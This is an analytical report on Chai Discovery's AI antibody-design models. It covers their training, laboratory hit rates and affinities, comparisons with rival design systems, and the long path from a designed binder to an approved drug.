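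A model trained on an antibody for a target could do well on that target by copying the antibody, so Chai trained both submodules only on structures from before 30 September 2021. It also chose 52 test targets that didn't resemble any protein with a known antibody structure from before that date. Two proteins counted as similar if they matched over at least 80% of the target's length and at least 70% of the amino acids in the matching part were identical. Proteins less similar than that can still have much the same shape, so Chai repeated the analysis on 43 targets that passed a much stricter filter and got similar results.

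For Chai-2d, Chai also removed from the training data every structure containing a protein similar to a test target, with or without an antibody. The report mentions only the date cutoff for Chai-2f, so this folding submodule may have learned from structures of some test targets attached to their natural partners. Those structures wouldn't show an antibody to copy, but they could make the targets easier to assess than unfamiliar ones.

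All 52 targets had known structures, which is a bigger difference from some real projects. If a drugmaker's target has no known structure, the scientist has to start from a predicted one, and any errors in it become part of the model's input.

### From Chai-1 to Chai-2

Chai-1, released in September 2024, predicts the structures of proteins, DNA, RNA, small molecules and combinations of them, but it can't design new molecules. Chai Discovery's *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) reports a 77% success rate on a standard test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Users can also give Chai-1 data from laboratory experiments. In Chai's tests, specifying a handful of residues known to be involved in binding doubled the accuracy of its antibody-target predictions. Scientists give Chai-2 the same kind of information when they enter an epitope.

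Anyone can download and run Chai-1. The downloadable version was limited to non-commercial use when the preprint, *Chai-1* (2024), came out, but Chai's model card now lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Chai released the trained model and the code for running it. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues released the same for their similar model, Boltz-1, along with its training code and data.

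Chai built at least two intermediate systems over the following months: Chai-1.5, an improved folding model, and Chai-1d, a prototype that designed miniproteins. Chai-2 isn't open, though Chai Discovery announced early access for selected partners. Outside scientists can read the results but can't rerun the tests.

Some protein design models are still open. The Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (December 2025) announced a general protein design model with public training code, so other laboratories can adapt it to new problems and train it on their own data. The institute argues that closed tools can't speed up science in the same way.

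### The case for simpler models and more data

McPartlon counts 23 distinct submodules in Chai-1. He told Sequoia Capital that this made the model hard to improve, because researchers had to understand how each part behaved. The founders now prefer simpler models trained with more data and computing power. They often refer to "the bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that general AI methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in researchers' own knowledge.

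McPartlon gave the example of glycosylation, the attachment of sugars to a protein. These sugars can cover an epitope. Cells attach many of them at recognisable places, and one common pattern is asparagine, then almost any amino acid, then serine or threonine. McPartlon thinks a large enough model will learn such patterns without a special module for sugars, because learning them reduces its training error. He said the team had several times considered adding a 24th module to reach a particular target, and had asked whether it would help with other targets too.

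The company looks for scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its developers increase the model's size, data or computing. A typical one has the form

error = E + a / C^b

where C is the amount of computing, E is the error that no amount of computing removes, and a and b are constants that researchers find by experiment. If b is 0.1, ten times as much computing removes about a fifth of the avoidable error. A reliable law of this kind lets a company estimate what a larger model would gain before paying for it. McPartlon indicated that Chai has found such laws but didn't give details, and the company hasn't published them.

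Chai has increased its computing power. It started with 128 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and McPartlon said it was difficult to keep training runs going for months. Chai says it will also use part of the Series C for more data and computing.

Public information about Chai-2 only weakly supports the argument about simplicity. Boitreaud and colleagues call it a single end-to-end model, but they also say it contains several submodules and that the folding part has an architecture similar to Chai-1's. Chai's folding accuracy doubled in less than a year without any obvious simplification. More data, better training or the extra rounds of refinement could all have contributed.

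Some of the better evidence for general models in biology comes from outside Chai. RFdiffusion3 replaced several specialised design tools with one general model. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code, with laboratory evidence of binding for five targets. The binding test used small proteins, which are easier to design than antibodies. The result is striking support for the view that large general models can learn biology, but it is less clearly good news for Chai. Chai trains its models from scratch on biological data and could eventually face competition from general models, including those of OpenAI, which is an investor in Chai.

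A serious objection to the scaling argument is that biology has less data suitable for training than language does. Sequences are plentiful, but Meier acknowledged that many are noisy or of little use. Experimental structures are expensive and accumulate slowly. If the number of antibody-target structures limits the models, training a larger network on the same structures may not help much.

### Laboratory results as training data

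Chai makes some of its own data. Its scientists use the models to design antibodies, then test the antibodies in the laboratory. The results can help train the next model.

This only became practical once a reasonable share of the designs worked. At the old hit rate of 0.1%, testing 1,000 designs produced about one success, which gave researchers very little to learn from. At the roughly 15% that Meier cites for Chai-2, the same test produces about 150, enough to compare their properties. In information theory, a yes-or-no test yields at most one bit of information, when both answers are equally likely. By this rough measure, testing one design yields about 0.01 bits on average at a hit rate of 0.1% and about 0.6 bits at 15%, some 50 times as much.

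Meier compared this with his time at OpenAI, where researchers tried reinforcement learning on the first GPT model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training favours the ones that score well. The attempt failed because the model was too weak to produce enough good answers, but the method worked on later models. Meier thinks protein design models are now reaching the same stage.

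Laboratory data is slow to collect and noisy. A test takes days or weeks, while a computer can check a piece of code in seconds. Meier said that if a laboratory's results vary by five percentage points either way, there may be no real difference between success rates of 16%, 17% and 18%. Chai therefore needs either large improvements or many repeated tests to tell whether a new model is better. It hasn't said how much laboratory data went into any of its models.

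Drugmakers have much larger private collections of such results, and some pay Chai to train custom models on them.

### Chai-3

According to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Chai Discovery Enters License Agreement with Pfizer to Accelerate Drug Discovery* (2026), Chai-3 has double the success rate of Chai-2, handles a wider range of targets and is better at designing multispecific molecules, which bind more than one target. Meier told Sequoia Capital that multispecific antibodies didn't work with Chai-2 at first, so designing them better would be a considerable advance.

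Chai doesn't appear to have published a technical report on Chai-3 as of early December 2026. Coverage of the launch doesn't give the model's architecture, training data or test targets, so it's unclear whether Chai-3 is the simpler model the founders have been arguing for. It's also unclear which success rate is said to have doubled. It is much more likely to be the hit rate, which would rise from Chai-2's 16% to about 32%. Chai-2 also had a target success rate of 50%, but doubling that would mean finding a binder for every target. Without knowing the targets and the definition of success, nobody outside the company can compare the two models properly.

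## What laboratory tests show about the designs

Chai published its fullest results in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, which describes its June 2025 test of Chai-2. The team used the model to design antibodies against 52 targets with no known antibody, then produced up to 20 designs per target in each format and tested which ones bound.

| Format | Designs that bound | Hit rate | Targets with at least one binder |
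|---|---|---|---|
| scFv | 68 of 496 | 13.7% | 21 of 43 |
| VHH | 41 of 205 | 20.0% | 10 of 18 |
| All antibodies | 109 of 701 | 15.5% | 26 of 52 |
| Miniproteins (separate test) | 75 of 111 | 68% | 5 of 5 |

The scFv and VHH target counts add up to more than 52 because the team tested some targets in both formats. Chai rounds the overall hit rate to 16%.

### How the test worked

The targets were proteins that suppliers had in stock. This kept the team from hand-picking easy ones, but it also made the panel unlike a drugmaker's project list. Several of the proteins, such as UBC9 and UNG, work inside cells, which antibody drugs rarely enter. Proteins that are hard to purify, including many receptors embedded in cell membranes, are mostly missing. The panel is therefore a better test of how broadly the model works than of how well it does on the targets drugmakers care about most.

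Chai ran the model once per target, and nearly every run was its first attempt at a binder for that target, so the team couldn't have raised the hit rate by retrying failures.

The team measured binding with bio-layer interferometry. They attached copies of a design to the tip of an optical sensor and dipped it into a solution of the target. When target molecules attach, they thicken the layer on the tip, which shifts the pattern of light reflected from it. For ten targets, the team swapped the roles, attaching the target to the tip. A design counted as a hit if its signal had the shape of a binding curve and was both more than 0.1 nanometres above background and more than three times the background. Every target had a positive control, a molecule already known to bind it.

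Weak binders can pass this threshold because the first screen used a very high concentration, 5 or 10 micromolar. At 5 micromolar, a design with a KD of 5 micromolar is occupied half the time, and one with a KD of 1 nanomolar is occupied almost all the time. Both could count as hits, although the second binds 5,000 times more tightly.

The number of designs tested also varied, from 19 for some targets to four or five for others. Boitreaud and colleagues don't explain why. The ranking step may have selected only a few designs, or the laboratory may have failed to produce some of the proteins. In the second case, the hits would be a smaller share of all the designs Chai ordered. If Chai had ordered the full 20 designs for each of the 61 combinations of target and format (43 scFv and 18 VHH), the 109 hits would be 8.9% of 1,220 designs. That is a lower limit, and the real figure is probably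 closer to 15.5%.

### A few targets produced most of the hits

The average hit rate is a poor guide to what will happen with any one target. Spread evenly, 701 designs over 52 targets is about 13.5 each. If every design had a 15.5% chance of binding, the share of targets with at least one binder would be

1 − (1 − 0.155)^13.5 ≈ 0.90

or 90%. The uneven number of designs per target brings this down a little, perhaps to 85%. The actual share was 50%, so the model must do much better on some targets than on others.

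Chai lists all 23 combinations of target and format that produced at least two hits. In those combinations, 101 of 267 designs bound (38%), compared with 8 of 434 (just under 2%) in the other 38. Grouping the combinations by their results exaggerates the difference, but chance alone wouldn't produce one this large.

Six targets account for 56 of the 109 hits. One is leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. Eleven of the 16 designs for leptin bound it, including all seven scFvs. No design bound interleukin-3, interleukin-20 or PD-L2, which are all immune proteins.

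The most extreme result was for TNFL9, a signalling protein of the immune system, which all 15 VHH designs bound. Without this target, the VHH hit rate would be 26 of 190, or 13.7%, the same as for scFvs. So the test doesn't show that the model is better at designing nanobodies than scFvs.

The TNFL9 result itself is also in some doubt. Nabla Bio's *JAM-2* (2025), a technical report from one of Chai's competitors, points out that TNFL9 naturally forms groups of three, while the version Chai bought carried a tag that joins proteins in pairs. Chai hadn't checked whether this produced larger clusters. A cluster can attach to several copies of an antibody at once, so it stays on the sensor even when one contact comes loose. This effect, called avidity, can make a weak binder look strong. If two contacts were each open 10% of the time and opened independently, both would be open only 1% of the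 time. Nabla has an interest in finding fault with Chai's best result, but the concern is reasonable, and a test with a single copy of the target could settle it.

The 50% target success rate matters more than the hit rate to a drugmaker with a particular target in mind, because ordering more designs is cheap, while switching targets usually means developing a different drug. The tests covered only 52 targets, so the true success rate for proteins of this kind could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

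### How tightly and how selectively the designs bind

Chai published the full range of affinities for its miniproteins, but only examples for its antibodies. The largest group of examples comes from an experiment on whether designs bind the wrong protein:

| Target | Designs measured | KD | Could avidity affect the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIF | 4 | 9 to 227 nanomolar | No |
| Leptin | 5 | 270 nanomolar to 3.5 micromolar | No |
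| Growth hormone | 3 | 910 nanomolar to 2 micromolar | No |
| EPCR | 3 | 27 to 162 nanomolar | Yes |
| Ephrin-A5 | 5 | below 1 to 19 nanomolar | Yes |
| STC2 | 3 | about 1 micromolar | Yes |

Among the 12 designs without avidity, the median KD is about 540 nanomolar, and only one is below 10 nanomolar. That one binds LIF, which wasn't among the 52 test targets because it already has a known antibody. Most of these designs would need to bind perhaps a hundred times more tightly to match approved antibodies. The 12 aren't a random sample, so the median for all 109 hits could be quite different. Boitreaud and colleagues acknowledge that drugs often need picomolar binding, and expect that testing more designs per target would find tighter binders.

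Leptin had one of the highest hit rates in the test, but its best measured design has relatively low affinity, with a KD of 270 nanomolar.

In the same experiment, the team tested each of the 23 designs against two proteins it wasn't meant to bind. Only one of these 46 pairings showed any binding. This is encouraging because even weak unwanted binding should be visible at the high concentration used, 5 micromolar. But a patient's body contains thousands of other proteins. To check more broadly for binding to unrelated substances, the team exposed two scFvs to DNA, insulin, a blood protein, virus particles and a bacterial toxin. Both showed about as little unwanted binding as antibodies that had been developed as drugs.

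Chai also tried some tasks that drugmakers commonly need done, including designing binders against two epitopes of CCL2, a protein that attracts immune cells. Four of 20 VHHs and 5 of 20 scFvs bound. The best had KDs of 82 nanomolar and 3.3 micromolar.

In the run to design antibodies that bind both the human and monkey versions of a protein, four of 14 designs bound the monkey protein, but only one of these also bound the human one. That design had a KD of 77 nanomolar for the human protein and 121 nanomolar for the monkey protein. One success is enough to continue a project, but the three designs that bound only the monkey protein suggest that the model can't yet meet both requirements reliably.

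The June report left open where on the targets the antibodies attached. The team also tested only antibody fragments, which may behave differently as part of a full-length antibody. They estimated most developability properties by computer, and such estimates are still unreliable for new antibodies because the datasets they rely on are small.

### Full-length antibodies and harder targets

Chai addressed some of these gaps in November 2025 with *Drug-like antibody design against challenging targets with atomic precision*. This time the team tested full-length antibodies and found that more than 86% had strong developability profiles, comparable to those of therapeutic antibodies.

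The 86% is hard to compare with competitors' figures because pass rates depend on which tests are counted and where the cutoffs are. Nabla reports that a little over half of its JAM-2 designs passed all four tests, which measured how much antibody the cells produced, how much of it stayed in single copies, how water-repellent it was, and how much it stuck to other things. If 86% of antibodies passed each of four independent tests, about 55% would pass all four. Chai's designs may well be easier to develop than Nabla's, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to establish that.

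inventcures' *Antibodies from Thin Air*, an independent comparison of design systems, puts the difference between the model's predicted structures and the ones Chai determined by experiment at less than 1.7 ångströms, roughly the length of one chemical bond. This is strong evidence that when a design works, it can work for the reason the model predicted. It can't explain the failures, because researchers can only determine the structure of an antibody on its target if the two bind.

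The preprint has two examples on harder targets. In the first, Chai designed an antibody that activates a G protein-coupled receptor (GPCR), a type of protein that winds back and forth through the cell membrane and carries signals into the cell. Many drugs act on GPCRs, but antibodies to them are hard to find, partly because the receptors lose their shape outside the membrane. Activating a GPCR is harder than binding it because the antibody also has to push the receptor into its active shape. inventcures identifies the receptor as CXCR4, which helps direct the movement of immune cells, and calls the design the first GPCR activator made by computer. The antibody had half its maximum effect at 164 nanomolar, or about 25 milligrams per litre. A drug would ideally work at a much lower concentration.

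The second example involves fragments of mutated proteins that tumour cells display on their surface. An antibody that recognises such a fragment could attack the tumour and spare healthy cells, but designing one is difficult because the mutated and normal fragments may differ by a single amino acid. According to inventcures, Chai's antibody to a mutated form of the cancer protein KRAS could distinguish the mutated fragment from the normal one and had a KD of 1.5 nanomolar, which is a drug-like affinity.

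The June test measured how often Chai-2 succeeds. These two successes on hard targets are examples of what it can do, and they don't give a success rate for such targets.

### The claims for Chai-3

Press coverage of Chai-3 has included the doubled success rate and a claim that its antibodies bind 100 times more tightly than Chai-2's. Both figures come from Chai, which has not released supporting data. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that Pfizer received early access to the model, but Pfizer has not released any test results either.

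Some reports said that Chai-3 halved the number of failures, which is a much larger improvement than doubling the successes. Halving Chai-2's failures from 84% to 42% would raise the hit rate from 16% to 58%, while doubling its successes would raise it to 32%.

华尔街见闻 describes the doubled figure as the success rate at producing antibodies that meet therapeutic standards, a stricter test than binding. The hit rate may therefore be the wrong figure to double. Chai hasn't published Chai-2's score on the stricter test. If 3% of Chai-2's designs met the standard, for example, Chai-3's rate would be 6%.

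Even a doubled hit rate wouldn't necessarily mean that Chai-3 works on more targets. In the June 2025 test, hits could have doubled without Chai finding a binder for any new target if 79% of designs, rather than 38%, had bound in the 23 best combinations. Chai hasn't given a target success rate to support its claim of a wider range.

The affinity claim could be the more important one. A hundredfold improvement would lower a KD of 540 nanomolar to 5.4 nanomolar, within the usual range for drugs, and could save months of work improving the first binder. It's unclear whether the claim refers to typical designs or the best ones, and whether Chai measured both models on the same targets.

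### GSK's own test

The best evidence from outside Chai is a test by the British drugmaker GSK. 华尔街见闻 describes it based on comments by Christopher Austin, GSK's senior vice president for research technologies. Austin met Chai's management in September 2025 after reading the Chai-2 paper, and recalled that he found the results impressive but didn't believe them. In January 2026 the companies agreed on an independent test, which they started in February.

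GSK chose the targets. Chai supplied only the sequences of its zero-shot designs, and GSK made the proteins and tested them in its own laboratory. GSK found binders for every target. Austin said the share of working antibodies and the strength of their binding exceeded expectations. The companies announced a collaboration on 9 October, and dpa-AFX's *Chai Discovery Collaborates With GSK For AI Integration* (2026) also says the collaboration followed a successful laboratory evaluation.

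This setup removes some of the main doubts about Chai's own tests. The company couldn't choose convenient targets, set the threshold for a hit or leave out failed designs. GSK was also deciding whether to become a customer, so it had a good reason to find problems before paying.

But GSK doesn't appear to have published the number of targets, the number of designs or the affinities. The number of targets matters a lot because success on only a few could be luck. If Chai's model finds binders for half of all targets, it would succeed on all of them one time in eight with three targets, and one time in 64 with six. GSK also picked targets it thought the model could handle, which probably raised the success rate. It's also unclear from the account whether the designs came from Chai-2 or an early version of Chai-3.

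Eli Lilly also evaluated a set of Chai's designs internally before signing its own agreement, 华尔街见闻 reports. Neither company has released those results. Lilly's decision to go ahead is a good sign for Chai, though a drugmaker might sign even if only some of the designs worked.

### Rival design systems

Chai has several competitors that also design antibodies from scratch:

- JAM-2 comes from Nabla Bio, a US company. Nabla tested it on 16 of Chai's 52 targets, which makes it the closest comparison available.
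- Latent-X2 designs scFvs, VHHs and small ring-shaped proteins. *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) reports binders for half of 18 targets, with only 4 to 24 designs per target in each format. It also includes tests of whether the designs provoke an immune response, which Chai's June 2025 report only estimated by computer.
- RFantibody is an open system from the University of Washington. An earlier version of this work is the benchmark for Chai's claim to have improved hit rates more than a hundredfold. In Institute for Protein Design's *Teaching AI to build antibodies from scratch* (2025), the researchers report working antibodies for most of the targets they tried, including bacterial toxins, viral proteins and cancer targets. Those against a toxin from *Clostridium difficile* had mid-nanomolar affinities and stayed potent as full-length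 antibodies.
- Origin-1 comes from Absci, Meier and McPartlon's former employer. It is aimed at epitopes for which no known structure shows how anything binds. inventcures puts its hit rate at about 4%.
- Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, released a set of open protein models in May 2026. It reports that binders designed with them worked in the laboratory with affinities suitable for drugs.

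OpenAI's general-purpose models compete less directly with Chai, since their binding test used miniproteins. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that 35 of 322 designs by GPT-6.2 bound their targets. GPT-6.2 wrote the designs, but specialist biology tools handled some of the other steps.

| System | Targets | Designs tested per target | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
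| Chai-2 | 52 | Up to 20 per format | scFv, VHH | 15.5% of designs bound; binders for 26 targets |
| JAM-2 | 16 of the same | 45 per format | Full-length, VHH-Fc | 18% and 39% bound; binders for all 16 |
| JAM-2, on GPCRs | 2 | About 730 | VHH-Fc | 11.7% and 3.8% bound |
| Latent-X2 | 18 | 4 to 24 per format | scFv, VHH | Binders for half the targets |
| RFantibody | Several | Thousands | VHH, scFv | Binders for most targets |
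| Origin-1 | Epitopes with no precedent | – | Antibodies | About 4% bound |
| Biohub's models | – | – | Protein binders | Affinities suitable for drugs |
| Chai-2, on miniproteins | 5 | 20 to 25 | Miniproteins | 68% bound; binders for all 5 |
| GPT-6.2 | 5 | About 64 | Miniproteins | 10.9% bound; binders for all 5 |

A VHH-Fc is a nanobody joined to the stem of an antibody. The stems pair up, so the finished molecule has two binding sites.

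### Chai-2 against JAM-2

Nabla chose targets on which Chai-2's results had ranged from complete failure to complete success. It compared its JAM-2 system with Chai-2 on seven targets for which Chai had made VHHs and nine for which it had made scFvs. On the seven VHH targets, JAM-2 found binders for all but TNFL9, while Chai-2 found binders for three. On the nine scFv targets, JAM-2 found full-length binders for five and Chai-2 found scFvs for four. Each of Nabla's two formats succeeded on the targets where the other had failed, so by combining them Nabla had binders for all 16 targets.

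JAM-2 had a large advantage in this comparison because Nabla tested 90 designs per target, 45 in each format. If 5% of designs bind a target, the chance of finding at least one binder is 49% with 13 designs, 90% with 45, and 99% with 90. The number of designs tested could therefore account for the entire difference in target success rate that Nabla reports.

Testing more designs doesn't explain JAM-2's higher hit rate, because it doesn't make each design more likely to bind. If the ranking works, testing more of them should lower the hit rate, since the extra designs rank lower. Nabla's 39% is an average over targets, whereas Chai's 20% for VHHs pools all the designs, but this makes little difference. Averaged over targets, Chai-2's VHH rate would be at least 22%, though on a different set of targets. For the two-chain formats, the difference between 18% and 13.7% is too small to show which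 model has the higher hit rate.

JAM-2's affinities look clearly better than Chai's. Nabla found at least one binder below 10 nanomolar for 7 of the 16 targets and below 100 nanomolar for 11. It measured these as full-length antibodies or VHH-Fcs made in hamster cells, which is how drugmakers usually produce antibodies, while Chai made its fragments in a bacterial extract. Nabla also avoided avidity in its affinity measurements wherever the target allowed. Part of the improvement could come from testing more designs, because the best of 90 will usually bind more tightly than the best of 13.

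For GPCRs, Nabla reported binding, while Chai reported activation. Nabla's best antibody to CXCR4 had a KD of 1.4 nanomolar on living cells. Chai's antibody activated the receptor, but needed a concentration of 164 nanomolar to reach half its maximum effect. Nabla also reported that 86 of the 736 designs it tested against CXCR4 bound.

### Why the other rates aren't comparable

The definition of a hit can change the result as much as the model does. Suppose a sensor gives a clear signal once the target occupies 10% of an antibody's binding sites. With the target at 5 micromolar, a design passes if its KD is below 45 micromolar, but at 100 nanomolar the KD has to be below 0.9 micromolar. Nabla used 100 nanomolar as the cutoff in one of its larger experiments. By this rule, 5 of the 12 Chai-2 designs measured without avidity would no longer count as hits.

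Hit rates also depend on the targets. Absci tested Origin-1 on epitopes without any known binding partner, and its hit rate was 4%. Chai-2's hit rate was 15.5%, but Chai chose epitopes that at least one natural protein binds. Chai-2's hit rate would probably be lower on Absci's epitopes, although nobody has published such a test.

RFantibody's developers could test thousands of designs per target because they used yeast display, so they could accept a low hit rate. Yeast display takes more work than testing a single plate, but it is routine in a drugmaker's laboratory. A team that already has the equipment and mainly wants one good antibody may not care much whether it came from 20 designs or 10,000.

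The miniprotein tests are a little easier to compare because Chai-2 and GPT-6.2 shared two of their five targets, PD-L1 and the receptor IL-7Rα. Chai-2's overall hit rate was about six times GPT-6.2's, and its results were 17 months older. At least for now, a specialised model is far ahead of a general one at this task. GPT-6.2's hit rate of 10.9% is still remarkable for a model not built to design proteins.

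### How large Chai's technical lead is

In June 2025 Chai had a clear lead, because no other group had published a double-digit hit rate for antibodies designed from scratch across close to 52 targets. By the end of the year, Nabla had reported a higher hit rate and tighter binding on some of the same proteins, and Latent-X2 had matched Chai-2's target success rate with similarly few designs. Chai-2 still had the largest panel of targets and some impressive individual antibodies, but it was probably no longer ahead overall.

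It is unclear whether Chai-3 has restored Chai's lead. If it really doubled the hit rate and improved affinity a hundredfold, it would be well ahead of JAM-2 as Nabla described it in 2025, but Nabla and the others have had time to improve their models too.

The main evidence that Chai is ahead comes from customers. Austin said that GSK had looked at every company doing AI protein design and had been very selective. GSK has seen competitors' data that outsiders haven't, so its choice is some evidence of Chai's lead. But drugmakers also choose a supplier for its software, its terms and its willingness to build a custom model, and GSK hasn't said whether it ran the same laboratory test on any competitor's designs.

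## From a designed antibody to an approved medicine

An antibody that binds its target in the laboratory is usually more than ten years and several hundred million dollars away from being a medicine. *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*, an article about Eli Lilly's deal with the AI drug developer Insilico Medicine, puts the usual development time at 10 to 15 years and the cost at more than $2 billion per approved drug. The cost is so high partly because it includes spending on the candidates that never reach approval, which are about 86% of the total.

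### The stages after a first binder

Researchers first test the antibody on living cells to check that it does something useful, because it can attach to a receptor without blocking or activating it. They then tighten its binding, convert fragments to full-length antibodies and repeat the developability tests. According to Forbes, as quoted by IntuitionLabs, Chai says that Chai-3's molecules bind as tightly as approved drugs in roughly half of cases. If so, many projects could skip most of the work of tightening binding, but they would still need the tests on cells.

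Next, the company has to manufacture the antibody. Its scientists insert the antibody's gene into hamster cells, pick a cell line that produces plenty of the protein, grow the cells in large tanks and purify the antibody. It usually takes about a year to get from a final sequence to material pure enough to inject into people.

Safety studies in animals run alongside this work. They are useful only in a species whose version of the target the antibody also binds, often monkeys. Even then the results can mislead. In 2006 six volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. All six suffered organ failure but survived. The antibody bound its intended target, and the harm came from what that target does in people. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to gradually replace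 much of the animal testing of antibodies with other methods.

Trials in people have three phases. Phase 1 usually gives rising doses to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests whether the drug helps, typically in a hundred or more patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then applies for approval.

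| Stage | Typical time | Cost per candidate | Share that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and optimisation | 1 to 2 years for an antibody | $14 million | 51% |
| Animal studies and first manufacturing | 1 to 1.5 years | $5 million | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | $25 million | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | $59 million | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | $255 million | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | $40 million | 91% |

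No single study covers all of this. The times and success rates for the trials and the review come from an analysis of 2011 to 2020 by BIO, the US biotechnology industry group. The trial costs come from a 2016 study by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues. The other costs and success rates come from a model that Steven Paul and colleagues at Lilly published in 2010, and the discovery time is Hui's estimate. The costs are therefore dated. The $5 million figure is also low for an antibody, because manufacturing alone can cost more.

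Multiplying the last four success rates gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering Phase 1 will be approved. BIO's figure for monoclonal antibodies is 12.1%, and *Antibodies to Watch in 2025*, an annual review from the Antibody Society, gives 14% to 32%. Antibodies probably do better because they rarely bind the wrong protein, and because drugmakers often aim them at well-understood targets.

### Nine days instead of nine months

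In the Sequoia Capital interview, Meier imagined cutting the search for a molecule from nine months to nine weeks, or even nine days. A nine-day search would save 8.7 months, or about 7% of a ten-year development time. Chai can't yet work that fast, since the laboratory part of its 2025 test alone took about two weeks. But nine weeks would already save almost seven months, so the further cut to nine days matters little.

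Other estimates are larger because they cover more of the discovery process. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, suggested AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline, though it couldn't replace safety trials in people. Insilico's programmes took roughly 18 months to get from choosing a target to a molecule ready for preclinical safety testing, compared with a typical five to six years, according to *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*. Insilico kept up that pace across more than 20 programmes between 2021 and 2024. These are mostly small-molecule drugs, though, and much of the time goes on choosing a target and improving the compound, so a tool that only finds binders can't save all of it.

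A faster search also doesn't change the odds of approval. Of 100 candidates that enter trials, about eight will still be approved, each somewhat earlier. A company gets more drugs only if it uses the time saved to start more projects, and it then has to pay for more trials.

### A better chance in Phase 2

Phase 2 is where most candidates fail. A drug's chance of approval when it enters Phase 1 is

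chance of approval = Phase 1 × Phase 2 × Phase 3 × review

With a Phase 2 success rate of 30%, a candidate's overall chance of approval is 0.52 × 0.30 × 0.58 × 0.91, or 8.2%. If the Phase 2 rate rises to 40% and nothing else changes, the overall chance rises by a third, to 11.0%. Out of 100 candidates, about 11 would then be approved instead of about 8.

The extra drugs would add to the total cost of trials, because more candidates would go on to Phase 3, the most expensive stage. At the costs in the table, trials for the 100 candidates would cost $10.9 billion instead of $9.5 billion. The cost of trials per approved drug would still fall by about 15%, from $1.16 billion to $0.99 billion.

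Chai's binding data support the saving in time. Evidence of a higher success rate in Phase 2 has to come from patients, because nearly all the antibodies that fail there already bind their targets.

### How AI-derived drugs have done in trials

*Big Pharma Bets Big on AI* cites a count of 173 AI-enabled drug programmes in clinical trials as of mid-2025. "AI-enabled" can mean that software picked the target, picked an existing compound, improved a known molecule or generated a new one, and only the last resembles what Chai does.

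| Drug | Company | Disease | What the software did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Takeda | Psoriasis | Helped chemists choose among compounds | FDA decision due March 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Insilico | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Picked the target and generated the molecule | Phase 3 |
| GB-0895 | Generate:Biomedicines | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody to a known target | Phase 3 |
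| ABS-101 | Absci | Inflammatory bowel disease | Designed the antibody from scratch | Phase 1; Absci sought a partner |
| REC-994 | Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Picked an existing compound | Stopped in 2025 |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Eczema | Picked the target | Failed Phase 2 in 2023 |
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Helped design the molecule | Stopped after Phase 1 |

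The FDA had not approved any drug discovered entirely by AI by the end of March 2026 (Tech Brew, 2026). Zasocitinib, a once-daily pill, could be the first approved drug that companies widely describe as AI-derived. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals in immune cells. A Phase 3 trial randomly assigned 606 adults with moderate to severe psoriasis to zasocitinib or deucravacitinib, an approved drug for the same enzyme, and neither patients nor doctors knew who got which (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). After 16 weeks, 36.5% of the patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Takeda reported no new safety problems. In its two larger Phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients, most of those who had responded by week 24 kept their response for months. The FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA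 to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

These are excellent results, but they aren't strong evidence for generative AI. The biotech company Nimbus discovered zasocitinib with software from Schrödinger that mostly simulates the physics of how a compound fits its target. Drugmakers also knew by then that TYK2 was a promising target.

Rentosertib is a better test. Insilico's PandaOmics tool ranked a protein called TNIK as the top target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Nobody had tried to treat the disease by blocking TNIK. About 30 generative models then produced candidate molecules to block it, and Insilico's scientists found their lead after making and testing fewer than 80 compounds.

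In the Phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the result is uncertain. Based on the ranges in the 2025 *Nature Medicine* report, the real difference between the groups could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, two months after publishing *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). That trial will test both the molecule and the software's choice of target.

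Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Generate:Biomedicines could dispute that, because in late 2025 it began two Phase 3 trials of GB-0895, planned for a total of about 1,600 patients with severe asthma. The antibody blocks TSLP, a protein that sets off inflammation in the airways. Another antibody to TSLP, tezepelumab, has been on the market since 2021, so the target is fairly low-risk. Generate used AI mainly to make an antibody that binds very tightly and lasts long enough for patients to need only two injections a year.

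#### Antibodies designed from scratch

Absci's ABS-101 is among the first antibodies in trials that a company says it designed from scratch with AI. Absci began giving it to healthy volunteers in May 2025. It blocks TL1A, an inflammatory protein that several large drugmakers were already targeting. That November, after early results, Absci said it would look for a partner instead of paying for further trials itself. Meier told Sequoia Capital that computer-generated molecules covered by some of McPartlon's patents from their previous company are now being given to patients, but he didn't name the molecules.

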